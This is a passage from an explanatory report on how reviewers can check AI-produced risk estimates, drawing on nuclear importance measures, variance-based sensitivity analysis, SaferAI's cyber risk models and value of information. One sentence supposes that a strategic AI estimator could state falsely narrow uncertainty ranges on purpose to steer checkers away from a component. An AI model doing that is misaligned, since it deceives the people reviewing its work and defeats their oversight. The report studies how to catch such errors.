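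This makes the pair much less vulnerable to an understated probability than FV alone. If the estimator had stated 0.00001 for the tank's shut-off instead of 0.01, the shut-off's FV would be 0.0002, far below the cut-off, but its RAW would be 21, higher than before. RAW alone would also miss some components. It would have missed the valve in the guide if the model had contained no common-cause events.

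### The cut-offs applied to the tank

All five of the tank's components exceed both cut-offs. The smallest FV is 0.17, more than 30 times its cut-off, and the smallest RAW is 4.2. The procedure would therefore rank all five high, which doesn't help someone who can make only one check decide where to make it.

Estimates with few components nearly always have this problem with FV. The FVs of all the components sum to at least 1, so their average is at least 0.2 with five components and at least 0.01 with a hundred. The average can fall below 0.005 only with more than 200 components. Individual components can still have a tiny FV if others dominate the estimate, as the timer relay does in the pressurised tank that Vesely and colleagues analysed. The relay's FV is about 0.0003, but its RAW is nearly 4, so it still exceeds the cut-off for RAW.

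The Nuclear Energy Institute took its cut-offs from values that regulators had accepted in similar applications and didn't derive them from the consequences of an error, so there is no strong reason to keep them for a different kind of model. If an estimate has only a few dozen components, it's more sensible to check the components in order from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out.

If reviewers need a cut-off, they can divide the decision threshold by the total. The result is the RAW at which a component would change the decision if it were certain to fail. For the tank this is 0.005 / 0.003 = 1.67, and all five components exceed it. With the higher threshold of 0.05, for a shutdown that costs 50 units, the cut-off would be 16.7, and only the backup cooling, the shut-off and the vessel would exceed it.

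### Checking the risk model itself

A ranking depends on the model behind it, and the NRC doesn't have time to examine every plant's model in full. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, divides the work into two stages. Qualified peer reviewers first compare the model with a national standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. NRC reviewers can then skip an in-depth review and concentrate on the key assumptions and any peer reviewers' concerns that matter for the application. Plants that use 10 CFR 50.69 must have had such a peer review.

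The second stage can direct scrutiny to assumptions that FV and RAW don't measure. For example, the total depends heavily on the assumption that the tank's two cooling systems fail independently, but this assumption has no probability of its own in the fault tree, so it has no importance measure. A reviewer who reads the model can still notice it.

Peer review still requires someone to look at the whole model. It saves effort mainly because a plant can use one reviewed model for many applications, which may not be true of an AI system's estimate for a single decision. The NRC can also still do a deeper review of new reactor designs, unusual requests and novel methods, and an estimate written by a language model would probably count as a novel method.

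### The South Texas Project

The rule grew out of requests from one plant, the South Texas Project. In 1996 the plant asked to reduce quality assurance for its less important equipment, and the NRC agreed the following year. The plant then found that other special requirements still applied whenever it replaced this equipment. It asked for a much wider exemption in 1999 and received it in August 2001.

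*South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company Requests for Exemption* (2001), from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reports that the plant had sorted about 44,000 components in 29 systems. *Program on Technology Innovation* (2006), from the Electric Power Research Institute, reports that 76 percent of the safety-related components ranked low. Only 1 percent of the other components ranked high. The share of safety-related components that stayed in the high-ranked group varied a lot between systems. It was 66 percent in the reactor coolant system and 32 percent in the auxiliary feedwater system.

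For the low-ranked safety-related components, the NRC (2001) lifted 15 of its 18 quality assurance criteria, including those for inspection, test control, purchasing and audits. It kept only those for design control, defective parts and corrective action. It also dropped leak tests for some low-ranked valves in the pipes that pass through the containment building. Other exemptions covered in-service testing and some rules on repair and replacement. The equipment still had to meet its original design requirements, including those for earthquakes. In return, the plant promised to upgrade, as far as possible, 372 ordinary components that had turned out to matter. The NRC said it agreed because both it and the plant could then concentrate on the equipment that matters most to public safety.

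The South Texas plant used importance measures to sort only about 2,400 components, roughly 6 percent, and the expert panel sorted the rest, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The plant's experience is therefore not good evidence that the measures can sort components by themselves, though it better supports the idea that a panel can extend a partial ranking to equipment that has no measure.

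The plant also had to estimate how much less reliable its equipment might become without the special requirements. No model existed for that, so it multiplied the failure rates of the low-ranked components by 10 and found that the increase in risk was still small. To support that factor, it produced records in which ordinary commercial equipment failed no more often than equipment with special treatment. But those records covered only normal operation, and many of the special requirements exist to make equipment work in an earthquake or a harsh environment. The committee still supported the exemption, but warned that the application might not be a suitable template for other plants because so much depended on the details of this one.

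### Objections to the procedure

The committee was more critical of the guide meant to extend the idea to the whole industry. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcommittee Meeting* (2004) begins with the committee's March 2002 objections to an earlier draft. The draft tested all the low-ranked components by increasing their failure rates by a factor of five, and the committee considered the justification weak. The committee also wanted proper uncertainty analysis, where possible, instead of heavy reliance on a few reruns. It objected that the panel's criteria were not explicit enough and that the draft did not directly assess the ageing of materials.

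The final guide addresses some of these points better than others. It lists explicit questions for the panel, including some about long-term containment. On uncertainty, it cites an EPRI study which concluded that the measures, together with the required reruns, were adequate. Doug True, presenting the industry's case at the 2004 meeting, said that a separate engineering code covered ageing in passive equipment such as pipes. One committee member worried that a plant might stop inspecting a low-ranked component and discover the damage only when it broke in two. Tony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute replied that low-ranked equipment would still have to meet some requirements.

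The final guide replaces the single factor of 5 with a suggested range of 3 to 5. The chosen factor must keep the increase in risk within the NRC's limits, and the plant's monitoring must be able to detect a rise in failures of that size. The first condition is nearly circular, because it lets operators choose a factor at which their plant passes the test. The second is more useful, because if operators can detect a threefold rise in failures, they can act before the risk exceeds what the test assumed.

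The Nuclear Energy Institute also argues that a large group of components is exceedingly unlikely to get worse all at once. This may be reasonable for pumps and valves, but it's a poor assumption for the components of an AI system's estimate. The same estimator produces all of them and may make the same kind of mistake in many, like the overstated factors Cao and colleagues found in share-price forecasts. A one-off estimate also has no series of failures to monitor. A checker who borrows this test should probably use a larger factor and treat errors in the same direction as likely.

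By June 2004 the committee was mostly satisfied. In a letter published by the NRC (2004), it recommended issuing the rule and called the guidance acceptable, but supported a trial period because the industry needed more experience. The NRC's staff and the industry still disagreed, mainly about how to monitor low-ranked safety equipment. Some NRC engineers had stronger doubts. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports that one argued in a formal dissent that the rule would not keep equipment reliable enough under accident conditions. The group says three engineers eventually accepted the draft sent to the commissioners but returned to the subject in a later memorandum.

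### A dispute over rare pipe failures

People still disagreed about the same questions in 2025. EPRI had proposed a new method for sorting pipes and other pressure-holding equipment. One criterion ranked a pipe high if its ruptures added more than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage. That contribution is the rupture frequency multiplied by the probability that a rupture leads to core damage. A pipe below the limit could still rank high under a sliding scale that gave weight to severe consequences.

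EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) includes the NRC staff's objection that a pipe that ruptures once in 100 million years could rank low even if a rupture was certain to damage the core. Earlier methods looked only at the consequences and ranked a pipe high if a rupture had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage. The staff also pointed out that plants could repair low-ranked pipes with lower-quality materials whose failure probabilities are unknown, which could make the rupture frequency used to rank those pipes wrong.

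This is the same choice as between FV and Birnbaum importance. FV measures the pipe's contribution to core damage, which depends on the stated frequency of a rupture, whereas Birnbaum importance is the probability of core damage after a rupture, so it doesn't depend on that frequency.

EPRI replied that a severe consequence isn't the same as a high risk, but it changed the method. It removed the sliding scale and added a rule that ranks a pipe high if a rupture has more than a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage, however rare the rupture is. This threshold is still 100 times more lenient than the earlier limit, which EPRI defended because the plant would still have a way to prevent core damage after the rupture. The proposal kept the test that multiplies failure rates, with a factor of 3, and the rule that the panel can't downgrade a high-ranked component. The NRC was still reviewing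 the proposal when EPRI sent its response in April 2025.

The tank's vessel is like such a pipe. If the estimator had put the probability of a rupture at one in ten million, the vessel's FV would be only 0.00004. A rupture would still certainly cause a release, so a rule like EPRI's new one would keep the vessel in the high-ranked group.

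## Sensitivity analysis when the component values are uncertain

A rule like EPRI's ranks the vessel high no matter how precisely engineers know its chance of rupture. Suppose the stated 0.0005 came from 50 ruptures recorded in 100,000 years of service by vessels of the same design. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.0004 to 0.0007, which would move the tank's total only between 0.0029 and 0.0032. The backup cooling has a tenth of the vessel's Birnbaum importance, but if its 0.02 came from 2 failures in 100 test starts, the interval would run from about 0.002 to 0.07, and the total from 0.0012 to 0.008. People would then gain almost nothing by checking the vessel's figure, but checking the backup's could change the total a lot.

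Importance measures can't show this difference because analysts calculate them from single values. In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith varied the uncertain probabilities in a risk model for NASA lunar missions and recorded the RAW of each event. The ranges overlapped so much that nobody could say with certainty which events were important.

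Sensitivity analysis therefore works with a range of values for each component.

### Changing one component at a time

Suppose the estimator now gives two possible values for each of the tank's five components. For A, B, C and D, the two values are equally likely. The vessel has a 10 percent chance of a hidden defect, and its rupture probability is 0.0041 with the defect and 0.0001 without it. Each component's average value equals its original stated value. For now, the components are independent, so learning one value reveals nothing about the others.

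A tornado chart has one horizontal bar per component. The bar runs from the total at the component's low value to the total at its high value, with all other components at their stated values. The widest bar goes at the top, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado. For the tank, the bars are:

| Component | Possible values | Total at low value | Total at high value | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
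| E: vessel ruptures | 0.0001 or 0.0041 | 0.0026 | 0.0066 | 0.0040 |
| A: main cooling fails | 0.05 or 0.15 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| B: backup cooling fails | 0.01 or 0.03 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| D: automatic shut-off fails | 0.005 or 0.015 | 0.00275 | 0.00325 | 0.0005 |
| C: somebody overfills the tank | 0.03 or 0.07 | 0.0028 | 0.0032 | 0.0004 |

The chart takes only two calculations per component and is easy to read. But the width of a bar doesn't depend on how likely the component's low and high values are. If the chance of a hidden defect were 1 percent instead of 10, the vessel's bar would be just as wide and still at the top, even though the high value would almost never apply.

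The chart also doesn't show the effect of changing several values at once. The high value of A alone adds 0.001 to the total, and so does the high value of B alone. If both are high, the total is 0.0055, not the 0.005 you would get by adding the two increases, because the two probabilities are multiplied.

### Shares of the variance

Variance-based analysis accounts for both likelihoods and combinations. The variance of the total is its average squared distance from its mean. Over all combinations of the tank's values, the total has a mean of 0.003, a variance of 3.80 millionths and a standard deviation of 0.00195.

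The first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of this variance that is due to uncertainty about one component alone. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) gives the standard formula, which for a total R and a component x is

S = Var(E[R | x]) / Var(R).

E[R | x] is the average total when x has a particular value and everything else varies. For the main cooling, the average total is 0.002 if A is 0.05 and 0.004 if A is 0.15. Each average is 0.001 from the mean, so their variance is 0.001², or 1 millionth, and the index is 1 / 3.80 = 26 percent. For the vessel, the averages are 0.0026 and 0.0066, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.004² = 1.44 millionths, so the index is 1.44 / 3.80 = 38 percent.

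For the tank, a shortcut gives each component's own contribution to the variance as (I × σ)², where I is the component's Birnbaum importance and σ is its standard deviation. This works because the total rises linearly with each component, at a slope equal to I.

| Component | σ | Birnbaum importance | I × σ | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00100 | 26% | 33% |
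| B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00100 | 26% | 33% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00020 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| D | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| E | 0.0012 | 1 | 0.00120 | 38% | 38% |

The first-order indices sum to 93 percent. Nearly all of the rest, 6.6 percent, comes from the interaction between A and B. Raising A from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 0.001 to the total if B is 0.01 but 0.003 if B is 0.03, and neither component's first-order index includes this difference. The interaction between C and D accounts for the last 0.3 percent.

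The total-order index adds a component's interactions to its first-order index. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if people knew every other component exactly. Analysts often use it because they would otherwise have to report too many separate interactions. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes that a model with ten inputs has 45 interactions between pairs alone.

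*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) describes how analysts use the first-order index to rank inputs and the total-order index to find inputs they can safely fix at one value. The first-order index also helps people choose a single check, because it is the average share of the variance that an exact check would remove. A component with a very low total-order index, such as C or D, can usually go unchecked.

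The reduction in variance is an average, and the actual reduction depends on what the check finds. If a check of the main cooling finds that A is 0.05, the variance of the total falls from 3.80 to 1.80 millionths. If it finds 0.15, the variance stays at 3.80, because a larger A increases the effect of errors in B on the total. B's share of the variance then rises to 59 percent, which makes the backup cooling the obvious next component to check.

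Checking both cooling systems would remove 59 percent of the variance, which is the sum of their first-order indices and their interaction. The vessel is the best single component to check, but a visit that established the values of both A and B would remove more variance than inspecting the vessel.

### How the variance shares differ from the importance rankings

Birnbaum importance ranked the components E, B, D, A, C. Ranking them by variance share keeps E first but puts the main cooling (A) level with the backup cooling (B), because B has five times A's Birnbaum importance but only a fifth of its standard deviation. The shut-off (D), which was third by Birnbaum importance, is now far behind both cooling systems.

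FV ranked both cooling systems first and tied the other three components for last. If every component had the same proportional uncertainty, the variance shares would follow the same order, and A and B would each have 16 times the share of C, D or E. The vessel comes first here only because its standard deviation is 2.4 times its stated value, compared with 0.4 or 0.5 times for the other components.

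The importance rankings are also uncertain, as they were in the NASA model. The Birnbaum importance of B, the backup cooling, is the probability of A, which could be 0.05 or 0.15. The Birnbaum importance of D, the shut-off, is the probability of C, which could be 0.03 or 0.07. There is a one in four chance that A is 0.05 and C is 0.07, which would make the shut-off more important than the backup cooling.

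### Estimating the indices by simulation

The tank has only 32 combinations of values, so a person can calculate its indices exactly. An estimate with a hundred components has too many combinations for that, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the ranges. The obvious method is to fix one component, average the total over many random draws of the others, and repeat for many values of the fixed component. With 1,000 values of the fixed component and 1,000 draws of the others for each value, this takes a million calculations per component.

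*Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) describes a much cheaper design:

1. The program draws M random sets of component values and stores each set as a row of a table. It fills another table with M new sets.
2. For each component, it makes a hybrid table by copying the original table and replacing that component's column with the column from the other table.
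3. It calculates the total for every row of every table.
4. It compares the totals row by row to estimate the indices.

A hybrid row differs from the matching original row in only one component. That component's total-order index is therefore half the average squared difference between the rows' totals, divided by the variance of the total. For the main cooling, the swap changes A half the time, and the total then changes by 0.001 or 0.003, depending on B. The average squared difference is 2.5 millionths, and half of that divided by the variance of 3.80 millionths is 33 percent, as in the table. The first-order index comes from comparing the hybrid table with the other random table, because their rows share only that component. The index is higher when their totals rise and fall together more closely.

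With D components, the method takes M × (D + 2) calculations. For M = 1,000, that is 7,000 for the tank and 102,000 for an estimate with a hundred components. A computer can do this in seconds if each calculation is just a fault tree's arithmetic. If each one required new answers from a language model, the method would take far more computation, and a tornado chart, which takes 11 calculations for the tank, might be the only practical option.

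A thousand rows may also be too few to separate D's 1.6 percent from C's 1.1 percent. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) points out that repeating the simulation with new random draws shows how large the error is, and that more evenly spread draws can sometimes reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. In the review's flood model, one output was linear. Its first-order and total-order indices were almost equal, and a simpler regression gave much the same results, so the Sobol indices were unnecessary.

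### When the uncertainties are linked

All of these shares assume that the uncertainties are independent, which is different from assuming that the failures are independent. The two cooling systems might fail independently while the estimator's errors about them are linked, for example because it took both probabilities from the same maintenance report.

Suppose the values of A and B are either both low or both high, with equal chances. The cooling cut set then has a probability of 0.0005 or 0.0045, which averages 0.0025 instead of 0.002. The mean total rises from 0.003 to 0.0035, although neither component's average has changed. Borgonovo and Smith prove that the total calculated from the stated values equals the mean total if three conditions hold: each probability depends on its own parameter, the uncertainties are independent, and the stated values are averages. They warn that the first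 two may fail in practice. The third fails if an estimator states each component's most likely value instead of its average, which for the vessel means 0.0001 instead of 0.0005.

The link between cooling systems A and B also changes the indices. Each system now has a first-order index of 72 percent, and the five first-order indices sum to 172 percent, so they no longer divide the total uncertainty into separate shares. The total-order index of each cooling system drops to zero, because anyone who knew the value of one would already know the other. A checker who skipped every component with a low total-order index would skip both cooling systems, the largest source of uncertainty.

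In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss (2017) studies a remedy from game theory. The Shapley effect of an input is the average amount it adds to the explained variance, taken over every order in which people could learn the inputs. Linked inputs share the variance they explain together, so A and B get 36 percent each, and the five effects sum to 100 percent. The calculation has to consider groups of inputs, which can take a lot of computing time, but Iooss shows that a fast approximation of the original model can keep that time reasonable.

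For choosing one check, though, the first-order index is still more useful than the Shapley effect. An exact check of A would remove 72 percent of the variance, because it would also determine B. A's Shapley effect is only 36 percent because it divides the credit for that variance fairly between A and B, so it understates how much the check would remove.

### The ranking depends on the stated ranges

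The estimator usually supplies the ranges as well as the values. If it had put the vessel's rupture probability at either 0.0004 or 0.0006, each equally likely, the average would still be 0.0005, and the total of 0.003 and every importance measure would stay the same. But the vessel's share of the variance would fall from 38 percent to 0.4 percent, and each cooling system's share would rise to 42 percent. The vessel would drop from first place to last only because the estimator stated a narrower range for it.

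The calculation can't show which range is right. An overconfident estimator mistakenly gives ranges that are too narrow, and a strategic one could do the same on purpose. A checker who relies on variance shares therefore needs evidence about how well the AI system judges its own uncertainty.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Some of the best evidence comes from the nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues, which SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published in December 2025. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities for the steps of an attack, such as getting into the network.

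In the general method described by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts first establish the values for attackers who don't use AI. They then estimate how each value would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, described by the hardest task it can solve on a benchmark. The cyber models use Cybench, which consists of hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which consists of real software vulnerabilities.

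Human experts estimated only one model, which covered a ransomware attack on a small company. For each value they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their answers and revised them. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. To limit the work, the researchers left out probabilities that were already at least 85 percent without AI. Selecting estimates by influence was sensible here, since raising such a probability to 100 percent would increase it by less than a fifth. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, still gives a cost of $10,000 and a duration of eight weeks for this one model.

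A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates. The program first fits probability distributions to each expert's answers. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating the draw thousands of times, with a new random choice of expert each time, would give a distribution for the annual damage. Drawing all the factors from one expert preserves any general optimism or pessimism in that expert's answers. If one expert thought both tank cooling systems unreliable and another thought both reliable, this method would give the mean of 0.0035 from the linked example, while mixing their answers would give 0.003.

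SaferAI's model also omits other links between factors. A commenter on its summary objected that profitable attacks would attract more attackers, so the number of attacks depends on the damage. SaferAI agreed that treating the factors as independent was a limitation. It had left the links out because modelling them would have required experts to estimate more numbers, perhaps badly.

### Simulated experts compared with human ones

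For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to simulate five cybersecurity experts. They tested this approach on the small-company ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent.

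Errors like these compound, so two factors that are each 70 percent too low make the product 91 percent too low. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The close match on probabilities is therefore a weak reason to trust the simulated totals.

The human figures are estimates too. In an earlier pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked two groups of experts about a single step, the creation of malware (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). Lorenz and Fritz calculate in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) that the two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one of the groups by only 5.0 points.

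The simulated experts in SaferAI's ransomware model also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. The human experts' distributions for total risk developed longer tails as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern and were more concentrated around the middle.

Narrow ranges can change the total as well as the ranking. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If a is 1, m is 2 and b is 15, the mean is 4. If b falls to 3, the mean falls to 2, although the most likely value hasn't changed. In the models of espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell when attackers gained access to current AI. The simulated experts had argued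 that AI tools might hinder attackers. They had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI, which Murray and colleagues say lowered the expected damage further.

### What drove SaferAI's results

Murray and colleagues published two analyses of their inputs. One uses Shapley values on a logarithmic scale to divide the change in total risk among the four factors. If AI triples the number of attackers and raises the damage per attack by half, the number of attackers accounts for 73 percent of the increase on this scale. No factor was the main driver in all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. In the other analysis, which covers the steps of an attack, five steps tended to matter most: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and causing the final harm. In the model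 that human experts estimated, gaining higher privileges accounted for most of the increase in success that current AI provided.

This analysis shows where the estimated effect of AI comes from, but a factor can have a large effect even if its value is known precisely. The other analysis examines uncertainty using Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how far the whole distribution of the total shifts when one factor becomes known. No factor alone explained the uncertainty, and the researchers concluded that all four contributed similarly.

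The finding that no single factor is enough does not by itself establish that conclusion. No component of the tank explains more than 38 percent of the variance either, but the vessel contributes 36 times as much as overfilling. The published analysis also covers only the four main factors, not the individual attack steps, so it gives little help to someone deciding which step's probability to check. In eight of the nine models, the ranges for the effect of AI came from the simulated experts.

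### Better evidence about uncertainty

Lorenz and Fritz tested language models' ranges against known answers. They asked simulated experts to predict how often various AI agents had succeeded on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The best guesses from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were good, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But across the models tested, the plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. A sensitivity analysis based on these ranges would often exclude the true value.

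The researchers also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with the same two models. In the first round, estimates from different simulated experts running on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same expert persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's views, the difference within a model fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models rather than by the final spread of one panel.

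Both panels of simulated experts estimated a ransom payment below even the figure for attackers without AI, and their written reasoning showed why. The briefing listed a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five experts in each panel had started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. Because so many made the same mistake, a range based on their disagreement would have given little warning of it. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median.

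## Value of information: which check could change the decision

A check can make the total much more precise without changing what the plant does. In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, proposed valuing information by how much it improves a decision. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) describes his thought experiment, in which a clairvoyant offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before the decision maker chooses. The information is worth the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it.

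### Learning everything and learning one component

For the tank it is easier to count costs than profits. Let a be the action (run or stop), v the true values of all five components, and C(a, v) the expected cost of that action if those values are right. Running costs 1,000 times the total risk, and stopping costs 5 units. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is

EVPI = minₐ E[C(a, v)] − E[minₐ C(a, v)].

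E[ ] means an average over the possible values, not the vessel, and minₐ picks the cheaper action. The first term describes the plant today, when it has to choose one action for all the possible values. In the second term, the plant learns the values before choosing, so the formula picks the cheaper action for each set of values and then takes the average. The EVPI can't be negative, because someone who knows the values can still take the original action.

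A check usually covers one component. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the average gain from learning one component x (or a group of them) exactly before deciding:

EVPPI(x) = minₐ E[C(a, v)] − E[minₐ E[C(a, v) | x]].

The innermost average is over the other components, with x fixed at one value. The plant then picks the cheaper action for that value of x, and the outer average is over all the values x could have.

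With no further information, the plant runs the tank at an expected cost of 3 units. Suppose engineers could learn which of the two values in the sensitivity analysis is the vessel's true rupture probability. There is a 90 percent chance they would find no defect, in which case the total would average 0.0026 and the plant would keep running the tank. There is a 10 percent chance they would find the defect, which would put the total at 0.0066. Running the tank would then cost 6.6 units and stopping only 5, so the plant would stop and save 1.6. The EVPPI of the vessel is therefore 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 units.

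Learning A or B alone could not change the decision. If the main cooling turns out to have the higher failure probability of 0.15, the total is 0.004, still below the threshold of 0.005. The total also stays below the threshold if only the backup has its higher failure probability of 0.03.

| Component | Cost of running at low value | Cost of running at high value | EVPPI | Share of variance | FV |
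|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main cooling fails | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 26% | 0.67 |
| B: backup cooling fails | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 26% | 0.67 |
| C: somebody overfills the tank | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.1% | 0.17 |
| D: automatic shut-off fails | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.6% | 0.17 |
| E: vessel ruptures | 2.6 | 6.6 | 0.16 | 38% | 0.17 |

The two components with the highest Fussell-Vesely importance are thus worth no more than the two that hardly affect the total.

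An EVPPI is an amount of money, so people can compare it with the cost of a check. Straub, Betz and colleagues consider this a main advantage over measures that only rank inputs (*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, 2025). If a release costs $10 million, one unit is $10,000, and knowing the vessel's rupture probability exactly is worth $1,600. A real check is imperfect, so it is worth less. A $5,000 inspection would therefore cost more than it is worth for this decision, even though the vessel ranks first by Birnbaum importance and by variance.

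Learning all five values would be worth about 0.201 units. Of the 32 combinations, those in which stopping is better have a total probability of 0.20, and in those cases stopping saves about 1 unit on average. Learning only whether the vessel is sound provides 80 percent of this value. Nearly all the rest comes from cases in which the vessel is sound but A, B and D are all high, which checking only one of them could not reveal. A and B can be worth checking together even though neither is worth checking alone.

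This EVPI covers only what people could know about the probabilities. A clairvoyant could also tell the plant whether a release will happen this year. The plant would then stop only in the 0.3 percent of cases with a release, which would reduce the average cost from 3 units to 0.015. That saving of 2.985 units is almost 15 times the EVPI, but no check can provide this information. Straub and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each component's value with the value of a perfect model, in which every learnable quantity is known but chance remains. The tank's 0.201 is the value of such a model.

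The value of a check depends on both how likely it is to change the decision and how much the change would save. In an example from Straub and colleagues, someone has to choose between three protective systems of different strengths. Learning the typical load on the system would change the choice 37 percent of the time, and learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it 36 percent of the time. But the second piece of information is worth more, €459,000 compared with €336,000.

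### Computing EVPPI in larger models

The tank's information values take only a few sums to calculate because its total is a sum of products and the uncertainties are independent. *Calculating Partial Expected Value Of Perfect Information Via Monte-Carlo Sampling Algorithms* (Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2007) shows that in such a model an analyst can set every other component to its average and vary only the one of interest. A tornado chart uses the same totals. If a component's bar covers its most extreme values and doesn't cross the decision threshold, the component's expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is zero.

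This shortcut can fail badly when the uncertainties are linked. Suppose again that A and B are either both low or both high. If A turns out to be high, B must be high too, so the total is 0.0055 and stopping saves 0.5 units. This happens half the time, so checking A is worth 0.25 units. Checking the vessel is worth 0.21 units here, so checking either cooling system is now better. The shortcut would leave B at its average and still value checking A at zero. Brennan and colleagues found a similar error in a model of two drug treatments. The shortcut worked well when the correlations were 0.1, but it sometimes gave values that were far too low when they were stronger.

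The general method is a nested Monte Carlo simulation, like the simplest method for Sobol indices. An outer loop draws many random values of the component of interest. For each value, an inner loop draws the other components many times and averages the loss from each action. The program records the lower average for each value, then averages these records and subtracts the result from the expected loss of the best action without information.

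Too few draws in the inner loop make the EVPPI estimate too high on average. With one draw, the program picks the best action for that single set of values, as if every component were known. For the tank, it would put the EVPPI of each component at 0.201, the value of learning everything, even though the true value for A is zero. With 100 draws, the average total for A = 0.15 would typically be wrong by about 0.0002, a fifth of its distance from the threshold, so the program would rarely record a false saving. Brennan and colleagues point out that repeating the outer loop more often doesn't reduce this bias, and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Too few draws for the cost without information make the EVPPI estimate too low on average.

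A nested simulation can also be very slow. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) describes a typical medical model that simulates 10,000 patients to calculate one result. A thousand outer draws with a thousand inner draws each would require ten billion simulated patients.

A regression can replace the inner loop, using only the results of one ordinary simulation. Each row of those results contains a random set of component values and the cost or benefit of each action. For each action, the analyst plots the cost or benefit against the component of interest and fits a smooth curve through the points. The scatter around the curve comes from the other components, so the height of the curve estimates the average result for each value of the component. The analyst then picks the action with the best fitted result in each row,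 averages those results, and subtracts as before. For the tank, the fitted cost of running would be about 2.6 units if the vessel is sound and 6.6 if it has the defect.

Strong and colleagues tested the regression method on a hypothetical model that compares two drugs using 19 uncertain inputs. A year of life in full health is valued at £10,000. Learning the true value of every input would be worth £1,047. According to a very large reference calculation, learning how many patients respond to each drug would be worth £248, and learning how long the response lasts would be worth £536. The regression estimated these two values at £235 and £540 from 10,000 runs of the model, in less than a second. A nested simulation with the same number of runs, made up of 1,000 outer draws with 10 inner draws each, gave £352 for the response rates, and the researchers put its upward bias at about £131. The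 nested method would have needed about ten million runs to match the regression's accuracy.

The regression suits AI estimates because it needs no new answers from the estimator. Someone with the saved draws from a simulation like SaferAI's could calculate the EVPPI of each factor, but would first have to specify a decision and its costs.

*A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) ranks 28 uncertain inputs in a fictional but realistic model of whether to offer an influenza vaccine. All five methods compared put the same two inputs first. Learning one of the probabilities of clinical outcomes was worth about 1.1 in the model's units of money, and learning the loss of health in one disease state was worth between 0.5 and 0.6. No other input was worth much more than 0.5 by any method. The researchers concluded that uncertainty had little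 impact on the decision, even though the two options were nearly equal in value.

The nested simulation took around 55 minutes per input, or more than a day for all 28, while the simpler regression took almost no time. The methods agreed much less about the unimportant inputs. For three of them, both regressions gave zero but the nested simulation gave 0.06 or 0.07. These differences don't mean much, because the error in the estimated value of the current decision was alone about 0.04. A checker can therefore trust which inputs rank highest, but not the order of the lowest ones.

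### Adding a threshold to the importance measures

Calculating EVPPI requires a range for every component, but an estimate may not include any ranges. Borgonovo and Cillo propose a measure called decision worth, which combines the importance measures with a decision threshold. They emphasise that it requires no new runs of the risk model, because standard software already reports risk achievement worth (RAW) and risk reduction worth (RRW).

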